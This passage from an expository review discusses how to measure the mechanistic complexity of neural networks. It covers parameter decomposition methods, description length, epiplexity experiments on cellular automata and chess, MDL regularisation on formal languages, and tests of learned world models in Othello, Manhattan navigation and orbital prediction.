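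For a prime modulus, one can list the non-zero numbers as successive powers of a suitable base. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Since 2 is the second power and 6 is the third, their product is the fifth power, 5, which is the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. Multiplying two numbers therefore amounts to adding their positions in the list. When the researchers put the inputs in this order, they found that the network's representation used only a few frequencies and that its units formed clean groups by frequency. The network could learn this order as easily as the usual one, since it receives each number as an arbitrary symbol.

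A researcher who did not know about this ordering would have overestimated the size of the mechanism. The same could happen with any network, because a mechanistic description may be long only because nobody has found the right terms for it yet.

### More features than neurons

The units of a modular adder mostly specialise in a single frequency, so they are fairly easy to sort into groups. Other networks often represent more features (properties of the input) than they have units or dimensions, which is called superposition.

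The standard example is a toy network that compresses five input values into two dimensions and then reconstructs them. If only one or two inputs are active at a time, the network can assign each input an arrow in the plane, pointing to a corner of a regular pentagon. Suppose the arrows have length 1 and only the first input is active, with a value of 1. Projecting the resulting point onto each arrow gives 1 for the first input, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. A negative bias followed by a ReLU removes the unwanted 0.31s, and longer arrows can offset the bias's effect on the correct value. If many inputs are active at once, they interfere and the scheme fails.

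This network has two internal dimensions and five features. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) points out that a standard matrix method such as singular value decomposition can find at most two components in the network's weight table, so it cannot recover all five features.

Sparse autoencoders avoid this limit by rewriting a network's internal values as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary, which can contain many more directions than there are dimensions. But the number of features depends on the size of the dictionary, because a larger one often replaces a broad feature with several narrow ones. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) says that such methods do not yet give a canonical way to divide a model into reusable mechanisms.

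Minimum description length is a possible way to choose the dictionary size. Braun and colleagues cite work in which Kola Ayonrinde and others treat a sparse autoencoder as a lossy compressor of the network's internal values. To describe these values for one input, a sender lists the active dictionary entries and their strengths. Suppose each input needs 50 entries from a dictionary of 4,096, or 40 from a dictionary of 32,768. Identifying an entry takes 12 bits in the small dictionary and 15 in the large one. With 8 bits for each strength, an input takes 50 × (12 + 8) = 1,000 bits with the small dictionary and 40 × (15 + 8) = 920 bits with the large one.

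The sender also has to transmit the dictionary once. If each entry has 768 8-bit numbers, the larger dictionary takes about 176 million more bits, so it gives the shorter total only after about 2.2 million inputs. Counting the dictionary in the total prevents endless splitting on a fixed dataset, but the preferred number of features still grows with the amount of data, even though the network stays the same.

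### Splitting the weights into components

Braun and colleagues decompose the weights instead of the internal values. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, writes the network's weights as a sum of components, each with as many entries as the whole network, though most entries may be zero. A component can therefore span several units or layers. The method looks for components that meet three conditions:

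- They add up to the original weights.
- Each input needs as few of them as possible.
- Each component is as simple as possible.

They measure simplicity by rank. A table of weights has rank 1 if it is the product of a single column and a single row, which means that it reads one pattern from its input and writes one pattern to its output. More complicated tables are sums of several such products. Ideally, the method would minimise the following description length for each input x:

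L(x) = sum over the components in use of [ log2 C + α × rank ]

Here C is the total number of components, so log2 C bits are enough to name one. The constant α is the number of bits needed to state how strongly each rank-1 piece affects the output.

Consider two rank-1 pieces that are sometimes active together. As separate components, they take 2 log2 C + 2α bits when both are active and log2 C + α when only one is. As a single component, they always take log2 C + 2α. Merging them therefore saves bits if, out of all the inputs that use either piece, the share that use both is greater than

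α / (α + log2 C)

With 1,024 components, this threshold is one sixth if α is 2, one half if α is 10, and four fifths if α is 40. Braun and colleagues describe α as setting the resolution of the decomposition. If α is zero, everything merges into one component, and if α is very large, every component has rank 1. The number of mechanisms therefore depends partly on the α the user chooses.

The formula also leaves out the bits needed to describe the components. It measures how much of the mechanism an input uses, assuming the receiver already has a complete list of components. Like the requential code, it counts facts along with laws. For example, Braun and colleagues suggest that a network's knowledge that the sky is blue could be a single mechanism spread over many layers.

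Computers cannot easily minimise this formula, so the method minimises an approximation. It estimates the importance of each component from the slope of the network's output, keeps the most important ones, and trains them to reproduce the output without the others. The user has to choose how many to keep, and the results are sensitive to this choice.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, developed a cheaper and more stable method. It splits each table of weights into rank-1 pieces, and a small trained network predicts the importance g of each piece for a given input, from 0 to 1. The method then multiplies every piece by a random number between g and 1 and checks whether the output stays the same. The training objective is

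error in the summed weights + error in the outputs under random weakening + β × (sum of g^p)

where β and p are positive constants. The last term pushes the importances towards zero, and the output error pushes them back up for pieces that the input really needs. A separate step has to group pieces that always act together into larger components.

The random weakening rules out decompositions that are only lookup tables. Such a decomposition could have a separate component for every training input, each giving the right output for that input alone, plus one last component to make the sum match the original weights. Each input would then need just one component, but the decomposition would have nothing to do with how the network works. This scheme fails when the unused components are partly switched on.

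### Toy networks with known parts

Both groups tested their methods on small networks whose mechanisms they thought they knew. One was the superposition network described above. Another was trained to compute 100 simple functions of the form x + ReLU(x) with only 50 hidden units, so each unit had to contribute to several functions.

| Network | Expected parts | Attribution-based method | Stochastic method |
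|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 5 | 5, with weights 11% too small | 5, with weights within 1% |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 40 | 40, with weights 6–7% too small | 40, with weights within 1% |
| 5 features, plus a layer that copies its 2 inputs | 5, plus one of rank 2 | Failed | 5, plus two pieces that act together |
| 100 functions, input weights | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 functions, output weights | Uncertain | 100 | One of rank 50 |

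The methods can recover features from superposition. The stochastic method also worked when the 100 or so functions were spread over two or three layers. The older method made more errors with two layers and worked poorly with more than two.

The last row matters most for counting mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues did not know in advance whether the output weights held a separate mechanism for each function or one mechanism that passed on all the results together. The older method found 100 components, while the newer one found 50 pieces that always acted together, which they interpret as a single component. They think the older result was wrong because of a poor choice of how many components to keep. But when they made the penalty on importance too strong, the newer method also split these weights into roughly one piece per function, with larger errors in the output. Those errors are a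 reason to prefer the single component, but finding it took some tuning.

Braun and colleagues also built a network by hand, so its parts were known. It uses ten hidden units to compute each of four wavy curves and adds up the curves that a set of switches selects. Their method approximately recovered the four parts but put some weights in the wrong component. They describe this result as cherry-picked from many runs and say that small changes in the settings often ruined the decomposition. They suggest that a hand-built network may be harder to decompose than a trained one.

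### A language model in ten thousand pieces

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) extended the stochastic method to a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They weakened unused pieces at random and also searched for the combination of weakenings that would do the most damage. They allowed up to 38,912 rank-1 pieces, but the decomposition used only 9,972, with an average of 205 for each token of text.

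Taken together, the pieces don't make the model any shorter to describe. A rank-1 piece of one of this model's attention tables has 768 + 768 numbers, and one from a feed-forward table has 768 + 3,072. The 9,972 pieces therefore contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, while the tables they replace contain about 28 million. A single prediction is shorter to describe, because 205 pieces contain only 1 to 3 per cent as many numbers as the original tables.

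Many of the pieces have roles that people can recognise. One responds to "and", "or", "but" and "&", and another to words about position in time. The pieces are often better units of analysis than the parts in the architecture. For example, one of the model's attention heads mostly attends to the previous token. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this behaviour to a pair of pieces that spans several heads, although researchers would usually count it as one mechanism in one head. Removing the pair's contribution destroyed attention to recent tokens in every head where it had been moderate or strong.

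In a separate comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available pieces by a factor of eight, and the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. They also tested transcoders, which use a dictionary of features to imitate a layer's computation. The transcoders used nearly every entry, whether the dictionary had about 4,000 or 32,000. The stable count of pieces is the best evidence so far that a count of mechanisms can reflect the network and not just the size of the tool.

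But the count still depends on what the method penalises. Bushnaq and colleagues discuss a theoretical network that packs 64 rank-1 circuits into layers only 21 units wide. The circuits form groups of eight that share the same input or output units, so the sum of each group also has rank 1. Minimising only the number of pieces in use doesn't reward splitting the eight groups into 64 circuits. To encourage splitting, Bushnaq and colleagues add a penalty of roughly n × log2(1 + n) for a piece used n times, which grows slightly faster than n. A piece used on 1,000 tokens has a penalty of 9,967, while the penalties for two pieces used on 500 tokens each total 8,969. They say that this is just one possible choice and that they have no reason to think it is the best.

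The decomposition is also not completely faithful to the model. The model's loss on new text was 2.71. It rose to 2.84 when the researchers weakened supposedly unneeded pieces at random, and to 2.94 when they kept only the pieces with non-zero importance. The original model had reached that loss after about 12 per cent of its training. When the researchers searched longer for damaging combinations of pieces to weaken, the output changed drastically, so some pieces that seem unnecessary individually matter in combination. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a good decomposition doesn't have to withstand every attack, because some attacks exploit faint noise from circuits that hardly affect normal predictions. They don't know how much robustness is enough.

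They also acknowledge that a short description of the weights is only a proxy for a short description of the computation. The pieces of the network interact through nonlinear units, and they haven't yet explained most of those interactions. A network with a few simple pieces that interact in complicated ways could have a longer theory than one with many pieces that work independently.

### Including the wiring and the reader

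Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, propose a description length that includes connections between parts:

total length = wiring + contents of the parts + interpretation of the parts

The last term is the number of bits needed to relate the parts to concepts a person understands. They prove that the total is an upper bound on the length of the shortest explanation with the same content, since anyone who has the wiring, the parts and the interpretations can put the explanation together.

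A linear classifier with 64 inputs illustrates the first two terms. It chooses between two animals and two colours. Each weight takes 8 bits, and each part or connection takes 16.

| Description | Wiring (bits) | Weights (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One undivided table | 48 | 2,048 | 2,096 |
| Animal and colour parts that share an intermediate step | 160 | 1,664 | 1,824 |
| Separate animal and colour parts | 144 | 1,600 | 1,744 |

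The description that separates the two tasks is the shortest and probably also the easiest to understand. Gauderis and colleagues say that the exact bit counts matter less than which description is shorter, but the undivided table would be shorter than the separated version if each part or connection took more than about 75 bits. They worked this example out by hand and have not tested the measure on trained networks.

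A shorter description of the parts is an improvement only if it saves more bits than it adds to the interpretation. Nobody has a general way to measure the length of the interpretation, because it depends on what the reader already knows. The multiplication network, for example, is simple only to a reader who understands the discrete logarithm. Gauderis and colleagues suggest choosing a code that gives short descriptions to the kinds of parts people tend to understand, such as those with few connections. This works if people can understand the important regularities in networks, which Gauderis and colleagues call a conjecture.

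Researchers can also train networks to be easier to describe. Leo Gao and others, for example, developed weight-sparse transformers, in which most weights are zero. Gauderis and colleagues point out that analysing such a network directly explains that network, not an ordinary one trained earlier. So a small circuit in a sparse network doesn't show that a dense network with the same abilities has an equally small one.

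### Shorter proofs

Another way to measure mechanistic understanding of a network is by how much it shortens proofs about the network's behaviour, as Gross and others argued in 2024 in work cited by Braun and colleagues. This measure doesn't require counting circuits, because a decomposition is useful only if it shortens the proof.

The modular adder shows how this could work. Running it on all 12,769 questions can prove that it always adds correctly, without any understanding of how it works. If its scores followed the five-cosine formula exactly, they would depend only on the difference between the correct answer and the candidate answer. By symmetry, only 56 differences would need checking, and the correct answer would always score at least 2.4 higher than any other. A sixth frequency would add one term to each check, so repeating the mechanism would lengthen the proof only slightly.

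But the real network follows the formula only approximately. A proof also has to show that the remaining 5 per cent of the variation in the network's scores does not outweigh the margin for any question. That requires using the actual weights to bound the errors, so much of the proof's length could come from the network's imperfections rather than its theory of addition.

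## Networks trained on data from a short known law

Modular addition follows a short law that a network can apply in one pass. Other short laws take many steps to work out, and a network that must answer in one pass may need something longer than the law. Finzi and colleagues, who introduced epiplexity (the length of the model that best compresses the data for an observer with limited computation), trained transformers on several datasets of this kind. They knew the program behind each dataset, so they could test whether the model's length tracked the program's length.

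### Three rules of the same length

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all change at once. A cell's new value depends only on its old value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of values, so eight bits specify a rule, and the rule's number is those bits read as a binary number. Given a program that runs such automata, all 256 rules have the same description length, eight bits.

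Finzi and colleagues compared cellular automaton rules 15, 30 and 54. They gave transformers a row of 64 cells and asked for the row after 48 updates, without the rows in between. For each rule they trained networks of many sizes, estimated the networks' description lengths with the requential code of Qiu and colleagues, and picked the network with the shortest two-part code for a given amount of computation.

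| Rule | New value of a cell | Entropy left over | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | not left | low | low |
| 30 | left XOR (centre or right) | high | low |
| 54 | centre XOR (left or right) | medium | high |

Rule 15 copies each cell's left neighbour and flips it. After 48 updates the flips cancel out, so the answer is the starting row shifted 48 places, and the networks learned this quickly. Rules 30 and 54 have the same formula except that "left" and "centre" are swapped. With rule 30 the loss did not fall at all, while with rule 54 it fell slowly and kept falling as the networks used more computation.

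Rule 30 has a tiny law, but its output looks random. *The program is still there* (Silva, 2026) reports a 74.5-bit program that prints the first 500 values of the middle cell. The transformers found none of this regularity when predicting 48 updates ahead. Rules 15 and 30 therefore both have low epiplexity, Rule 15 because the networks learned everything about it and Rule 30 because they learned nothing. Epiplexity has to be read together with the leftover entropy, and even then it doesn't show how long the law is.

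The number of updates also matters. When Finzi and colleagues applied rule 30 only eight times, transformers learned to predict the final row from the starting row as well as is theoretically possible. The researchers also wrote a short program for a single update in RASP-L, a language restricted to operations that transformers can carry out easily. So transformers can represent rule 30, and its low score at 48 updates reflects the difficulty of applying it that many times in one pass.

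### Working backwards

Predicting the starting row from the final one was harder, and after eight updates of rule 30 the networks' loss stayed above the theoretical minimum. For an observer with unlimited computation, the order makes no difference, since describing X and then Y takes as many bits as describing Y and then X. Finzi and colleagues proved that the order can matter for an observer with limited computing time if Y is a one-way permutation of X, a reversible scrambling that is easy to compute but hard to undo. The leftover entropy is larger in the backward order, by an amount that grows faster than log n for strings of n bits.

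Another experiment made the networks work backwards by hiding part of the input. The starting row had 32 cells, the first h of which were hidden, and the network had to write out the row after four updates of rule 30, one cell at a time. Suppose, for example, that the rule is applied only once and a hidden cell has a 0 on each side. The new value in its place is 0 XOR (hidden or 0), which equals the hidden value. The network can only guess this value, which adds one bit to its loss. Once it has seen the answer, it can infer the hidden cell and use it to predict the next cell of the output. The program that generated the data never makes such an inference, because it has the whole starting row.

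With h hidden cells, up to h = 5, the networks reached the theoretical minimum of h bits per row. The computation they needed grew exponentially with h, as expected if they ran all 2^h possible starting rows through the rule and dropped those that contradicted the cells seen so far. Their estimated epiplexity also rose. A conventional program for this strategy would be only slightly longer than the rule, since it can try the starting rows in a loop. Presumably a network that has to check them in parallel must store more in its weights.

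The third experiment used Markov chains, random sequences in which each symbol depends only on the one before. Each sequence was 512 symbols long and was generated from a new random table, whose eight rows give the probabilities of what follows each of the eight symbols. The network received the table, with h of its rows hidden, and then the sequence.

The network can look up the probabilities for a symbol whose row is visible, but when the row is missing it has to estimate them by counting what has followed that symbol in the sequence so far. If C has appeared ten times and A followed it seven times, A is a good guess after the next C. The generator doesn't need to count because it has the full table. When some but not all of the rows were hidden, the networks' final loss matched the best possible result from combining the two strategies. The networks learned to look up probabilities before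 they learned to count.

Epiplexity was higher in these mixed cases than when the whole table was visible and the network only had to look up entries, or when the whole table was hidden and it only had to count. This supports using epiplexity to measure learned theories, since such a measure should rise when a network learns an additional method. It also suggests that epiplexity can't be used to infer the length of the generating program, which was almost the same in every case.

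### Chess in two orders

Finzi and colleagues also trained transformers with 1 to 160 million parameters on 5 billion characters of chess games. One version of the data gave each game's moves before its final position, and the other gave the position first. The final position can be worked out from the moves using the rules of chess, but someone who has only the position has to guess how the players reached it.

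With enough computation, both epiplexity and leftover entropy were higher for the position-first games. With little computation there was no difference, probably because small networks learned only surface statistics that are the same in both orders. Finzi and colleagues then took a 10-million-parameter network of each kind and trained it further on 50,000 examples of two new tasks. The two networks solved difficult chess puzzles about equally well, but the position-first network was considerably better at judging which side had the advantage in a position, and by how much.

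Finzi and colleagues take this as a sign that the position-first network had learned a richer representation of the board. The format of the tasks may also have contributed, since the evaluation task put a position first and asked for a judgement, which resembles the position-first training data, whereas the puzzles consisted of moves. People chose the moves in these games, so only the step from the moves to the final position comes from a short law.

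### When running the rule becomes affordable

In the rule 54 experiment, a network that could not apply the rule 48 times might still have learned a catalogue of gliders and other recurring patterns, like those in the Game of Life. If this explanation is right, the description should become shorter once a network can apply the rule that many times.

To test this, Finzi and colleagues had networks predict the row reached after 64 updates. Some networks predicted it directly. Others, which they call looped, first wrote out intermediate rows at equal intervals, predicting each row from the earlier ones. The intermediate rows counted towards both the computation and the message length. As the table shows, these rows make each prediction simpler, because information can travel only one cell per update.

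| Rows written | Updates per row | Old cells that can affect a new cell |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (direct) | 64 | all 64 |
| 2 | 32 | all 64 |
| 4 | 16 | 33 |
| 8 | 8 | 17 |
| 16 | 4 | 9 |

With 16 rows, a table of 512 (2^9) entries would be enough to predict every cell, while with eight rows it would need 131,072. In the experiment, only the networks that wrote 16 rows did better than direct prediction, and those that wrote two, four or eight did not.

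With little computation, direct prediction gave the shortest two-part code. As the budget grew, the best direct network predicted more accurately and had a longer estimated description, which fits the idea of a growing catalogue. Past a certain budget, the 16-row networks became the better choice, and the total message length and estimated epiplexity both dropped abruptly. Finzi and colleagues think these networks had probably learned to run the rule. Below that budget, a looped network did worse than a direct one, probably because it did not have enough computation to carry out all the steps.

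The drop occurred because a different network became the best one, whereas grokking happens within a single network. A network that predicts directly may keep its catalogue however long it trains. Finzi and colleagues also regard the drop as unusual. For text or images, running the underlying laws of physics would take far more computation than anyone has, so they expect larger compute budgets to reveal more structure.

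In a chaotic system, extra computation may not help. The Lorenz system consists of three short equations, and small differences in its starting state grow exponentially. Finzi and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the system's state after 30 Lyapunov times from its starting state, with each starting coordinate rounded to 10 bits. (One Lyapunov time is how long a small difference takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7.) By then the system has lost about 43 bits of information about where it started. A network trained without the starting state had nearly the same loss and epiplexity, so the starting state was of almost no use. The network had still learned roughly how often the system visits each part of its attractor, the region where it ends up. Those frequencies are knowledge about the system, but they don't include the equations or a way to run them.

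### Can a model be arbitrarily longer than its generator?

If running the generating program were always the best way to predict its output, a model would never need to be much longer than the program. One could then write

epiplexity of the output of G ≤ length of G + c

for every generating program G, with a single constant c. Finzi and colleagues conjecture that no such constant exists, even for observers with somewhat more time than G takes to run. There would then be no fixed limit on how much longer the best model can be than the program that produced the data.

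Generating data is a different task from predicting them, because a generator can pick hidden values and compute the data from them, while a predictor has to infer those values from the data. A predictor with unlimited time can do this with a short program that tries every possible hidden value. A predictor with limited time needs shortcuts, and different problems seem to need different ones.

The experiments support this reasoning but cannot establish the conjecture, because any finite set of results is compatible with a large enough c. The theorem that epiplexity can grow as log n does not settle it either. Its proof uses data from a program containing a secret key much longer than the amount of structure the theorem guarantees, so the theorem gives no example of a model that has to be longer than its generator.

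### An observer of one particular kind

The definition of epiplexity allows any program that runs within the time limit, but Finzi and colleagues considered only trained transformers in their experiments. They list this restriction among their sources of error and expect it to matter little in most cases, but it matters a great deal for the cellular automata.

An ordinary program that runs rule 54 needs 48 updates for each cell of the final row, or 96 logical operations. The smallest transformer in the three-rule experiment had about 3,000 parameters, so by the usual estimate of two operations per parameter it needed about 6,000 operations per cell, excluding training. The program is therefore faster and much shorter than any of the networks. If the observer may use any program within the same time limit, the epiplexity of rule 54 is small, and so is the leftover entropy of rule 30. The networks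 were apparently limited mainly by how many operations they could do in sequence, not by the total. The high score for rule 54 thus depends on what shallow transformers need to answer directly, not just on the data and a time limit. It is still a reasonable thing to measure if the aim is to understand such networks.

Small changes to the network can also make a law much easier to learn. *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?* (2026) reports that a two-layer transformer trained on two-dimensional automata had an accuracy of 25.8 per cent in worlds it had not seen during training. When the researchers also gave it the 3 × 3 block of cells around each cell in the latest frame, accuracy rose to 99.9 per cent, with an increase in parameters from only 166,000 to 167,000. The researchers had supplied the fact that only nearby cells matter, so the network did not have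 to learn it.

The absolute lengths are also uncertain because they depend on the code. But the requential code and the area above the final loss rank datasets similarly, so comparing lengths across rules is safer than comparing one network's length with the 8 bits of its rule.

Finzi and colleagues relied mostly on the networks' losses, code lengths and use of computation to infer what they had learned. They did not look for representations of gliders inside the rule 54 networks, or for a list of candidates inside those trained on hidden cells. Other mechanisms might produce the same curves. *Spatial Induction Heads* (2026) took a more direct approach. It trained two-layer transformers to continue automata with rules the networks had never seen, derived a two-stage mechanism that would do this in theory, and compared the networks' internal representations with that mechanism.

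### Exact networks that training abandons

The rule 54 networks could not easily run the law in one pass, which may help explain their long descriptions. That explanation is less convincing when a network of the same kind could represent the law exactly. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) studied such cases in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, using formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules.

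Their six languages were:

- aⁿbⁿ, which consists of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's
- aⁿbⁿcⁿ, which adds the same number of c's
- Dyck-1, correctly matched brackets of one kind
- Dyck-2, correctly matched brackets of two kinds
- nested sums such as ((1+1)+1)
- a toy fragment of English, with sentences such as "dogs think that dogs sleep"

The networks read each string one symbol at a time and gave probabilities for the next symbol. For each language, Abudy and colleagues had a small recurrent network that solved the task essentially perfectly. They had built some by hand and taken others from earlier searches. The networks for aⁿbⁿ and similar languages need counters, while those for Dyck-2 and the nested sums need a stack, a memory that returns the most recently stored item first.

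They measured a network's length by encoding its units, connections and weights, with every weight written as a fraction. In this code 0.02234 is longer than 1/10, although it is the smaller number, because it is written as 1,117/50,000. They then compared four training objectives. The MDL objective adds the network's length to the length of the data. Two others add standard penalties on the size of the weights: L1, the sum of their absolute values, and L2, the sum of their squares. The fourth has no penalty but caps the network's length at three times that of the exact network.

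The MDL objective has no slope for gradient descent to follow, so Abudy and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps those that score better. They included the exact network in the starting population. If an objective is right for the task, the search should keep this network or find one at least as good. The table gives the length in bits of the network each search selected and, in brackets, how far that network's loss on an exhaustive set of test strings was from the theoretical optimum.

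| Language | Exact network | MDL | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 139 | 139 (0.1%) | 460 (0.2%) | 600 (11.4%) | 430 (13.0%) |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 241 | 241 (0.0%) | 366 (0.1%) | 602 (3.2%) | 736 (0.6%) |
| Dyck-1 | 113 | 113 (0.1%) | 753 (7.5%) | 1,140 (10.7%) | 353 (15.1%) |
| Dyck-2 | 579 | 327 (2.0%) | 1,629 (16.1%) | 2,248 (21.3%) | 1,757 (12.5%) |
| Nested sums | 967 | 431 (−0.4%) | 1,268 (1.0%) | 1,200 (1.4%) | 3,004 (7.0%) |
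| Toy English | 870 | 414 (2.0%) | 1,215 (12.6%) | 1,330 (21.0%) | 2,625 (39.4%) |

The networks found with the other objectives fitted the training strings better than the exact network did, but in most cases predicted new strings worse. On aⁿbⁿ, for example, the L2 search reduced the sum of squared weights from the exact network's 15.00 to 2.92, and the length of the training data from 1,532 bits to 1,515. Both terms of the L2 objective improved, so this network scores better than the exact one however strong the penalty is. But the length of the network itself rose from 139 bits to 600. The exact network therefore scores better under MDL, with a total of 1,671 bits compared with 2,115.

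When Abudy and colleagues allowed only the weights and biases to change, the four objectives did almost equally well on aⁿbⁿ and aⁿbⁿcⁿ. On toy English, the gap was still 0.8 per cent with MDL, compared with 12.7 per cent with L1 and 39.3 per cent with L2.

They also trained three of the exact networks by gradient descent, with L1, L2 or no penalty. Predictions on the test strings got slightly worse in every case, while the encoded weights got much longer. On aⁿbⁿ without a penalty, the weights went from 274 bits to 5,524, but the gap from the optimum rose only from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent. The growth is largely due to the way the code writes weights as fractions. If training moves a weight from 2 to 2.0013, the fraction becomes 20,013/10,000, which takes many more bits even if the network behaves the same. A code that rounded unimportant digits would give a much smaller increase. The 20-fold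 increase is therefore no evidence that the network's theory became 20 times as complicated.

MDL did not always keep the exact law either. On Dyck-2 it chose a less accurate network that was 252 bits shorter than the exact one and needed only about 9 more bits to encode the training strings. A larger training set might have reversed the choice. On toy English, the chosen network gave some correct continuations a probability of zero, so its test loss would have been infinite if Abudy and colleagues had not replaced the zeros with tiny probabilities. MDL favours the shortest adequate account of a sample, which in these small tasks was often the law.

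Keeping a law is also easier than finding it. Earlier work by Lan and others used MDL and a similar search to learn several formal languages perfectly, but the search failed on Dyck-2. Silva's results help explain such failures. He studied searches that, like genetic algorithms, get information about a candidate program only from its score. If several parts of the program must change together before the score improves, then in the worst case the number of candidates to test grows exponentially with the number of parts. With ten such parts and eight options for each, the number of candidates is on the order of 7^10, or about 282 million.

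Abudy and colleagues suggest that MDL could also help transformers, but did not test this. One reason for caution is that the search also missed a short solution in the parity networks of Shaw and colleagues.

### A richer theory or a poor substitute

When a learned model is longer than the law behind its data, it matters whether the same network could have used the law. A network that predicts rule 54 directly may have no practical way to apply the rule 64 times. If so, a catalogue of gliders and collisions is a theory in its own right, and parts of it may be useful for other tasks. Finzi and colleagues cite work by Zhang and others in which models trained on complex automata, such as rule 54, did better on later tasks than models trained on simpler ones.

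Among the formal-language networks, an exact network for aⁿbⁿ with the same kinds of unit took 139 bits, while the one selected under L2 took 600 and predicted worse. The extra bits also gave it no speed advantage that could justify them.

Length alone cannot show whether a long model is a poor substitute or a richer theory, because gliders and needlessly precise weights both add bits. One way to show that it is a poor substitute is to produce a shorter network of the same kind that predicts at least as well, as Abudy and colleagues could do for their small languages. To show that it is a richer theory, we need some reason to think that no such network exists. Finzi and colleagues have a plausible reason for direct predictors of rule 54, but no proof, and they searched only networks that training had found.

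## Tests of whether an accurate predictor has learned the law

A model's length does not show what the model has learned, so researchers have also trained networks on data from known rules and tested whether the networks learned those rules. Some read variables out of a network's internal values, or change those values to see whether the predictions change. Others test the network in situations where it should fail if it has learned only a list of special cases.

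### The board inside an Othello network

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. A new disc flips any straight row of opposing discs between it and another disc of the player's own colour, and a move is legal only if it flips at least one disc. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a transformer that learned to produce legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without seeing a board or the rules. The researchers trained a small second network, called a probe, which accurately worked out what was on each square from the transformer's internal values. They then changed those values to match a different board position. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), the transformer's predicted moves changed to fit the new position, so it was using its internal representation of the board to choose moves.

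Linear probes, which can only add up internal values with fixed weights, did poorly at first. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) traced this to the labels. The earlier probes classified each square as black or white, but the network represents squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the viewpoint of the player to move. Linear probes succeed with those labels. As with modular multiplication, the representation had looked complicated because researchers had described it in the wrong terms.

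These experiments show that the network tracks the right state, but they don't measure how long a procedure it needs to do this. Storing the state takes only about 101 bits, because each of the 64 squares has three possible contents. Like statistical complexity, this figure measures memory, not the length of the rule.

The procedure appears to be long. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* argues that an eight-layer Othello network works out the state of the board with many independent rules, each covering a small part of it. The researchers could not rule out that the network also contains one compact algorithm, but they thought it unlikely. A transformer cannot loop over the board within a single pass, so it may need a separate copy of the flipping rule for each of the 960 combinations of a square to play on, a direction and a number of discs to flip.

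One commenter on the post suggests that a collection of local rules may be close to the best this architecture can do. Another suggests looking for grokking, in case longer training would replace the collection with something shorter. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe can recover the board even from a one-layer network. Such a network has too few layers to replay a game move by move, so it presumably applies rules in parallel.

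### Directions through Manhattan

A network can also predict legal moves without tracking the state. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe a version of Connect-4 with columns 1,000 discs high, in which play continues until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in over 99 per cent of positions, although it stores nothing about the board.

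They proposed two stricter tests for data that come from a finite set of states:

- If two sequences lead to the same state, the network should accept the same continuations after both.
- If two sequences lead to different states, the network should accept the continuations that are valid after one and not after the other.

The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result about formal languages, implies that any two different states have a continuation that distinguishes them. That continuation may be many steps long, so checking only the next step can miss the difference.

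Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on directions for taxi trips in Manhattan. Each sequence gave a start, a destination and a list of turns. A state was the current intersection together with the destination. One network learned from shortest routes, one from routes that were shortest after the distances had been randomly altered, and one from random walks. The researchers created detours by replacing some of each network's chosen turns with random legal ones. In the table, a perfect map would score 1 on both state tests.

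| Training routes | Legal next turns | Same-state test | Different-state test | Valid trips, no detours | 10% detours | 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, altered distances | about 100% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | about 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The first network found the true shortest route for 97 per cent of new trips, and a linear probe could usually recover its current intersection. But it rarely treated two routes to the same place alike, and it nearly always failed when a tenth of its turns were replaced with detours.

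Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map implied by the routes of the random-walk network. It had streets with impossible orientations and flyovers. When they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's errors, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so the network's mistakes were not just random errors.

Lack of storage cannot explain this. The real map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. It takes 8 bits per intersection to mark the directions in which streets leave and about 12 bits per street to record where it leads, or about 156,000 bits in total. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, even the smallest of these networks could store about 2,000 times as much.

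The training data seem to matter more. Shortest routes include no examples of what to do after a wrong turn, while random walks pass through each intersection in many different ways. Othello networks showed the same pattern. One trained on synthetic games did well on both state tests and handled detours, whereas one trained on championship games did poorly on the tests and failed as soon as detours began. Older tests had rated the two networks about equally.

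### Planetary orbits and the inductive-bias probe

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a transformer had learned a law of physics. They trained the model, which had 109 million parameters, on the orbits in 10 million simulated solar systems. On new systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. The mean squared error of its predictions one step ahead was about 1/6,000 of the error from repeating the planet's last position.

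Kepler could also predict orbits accurately from their elliptical shape, decades before Newton explained them by a force. To test whether the network had learned Newton's force law, Vafa and colleagues developed the inductive-bias probe, a way to infer a learner's theory from how it generalises from a few examples.

1. Choose a theory and the states it uses. In Newtonian mechanics, the state consists of masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
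2. Create 100 small datasets, each labelling 100 examples with a different simple function of the state.
3. Fine-tune (further train) a fresh copy of the network on each dataset.
4. Use all 100 copies to make predictions for the same new inputs.
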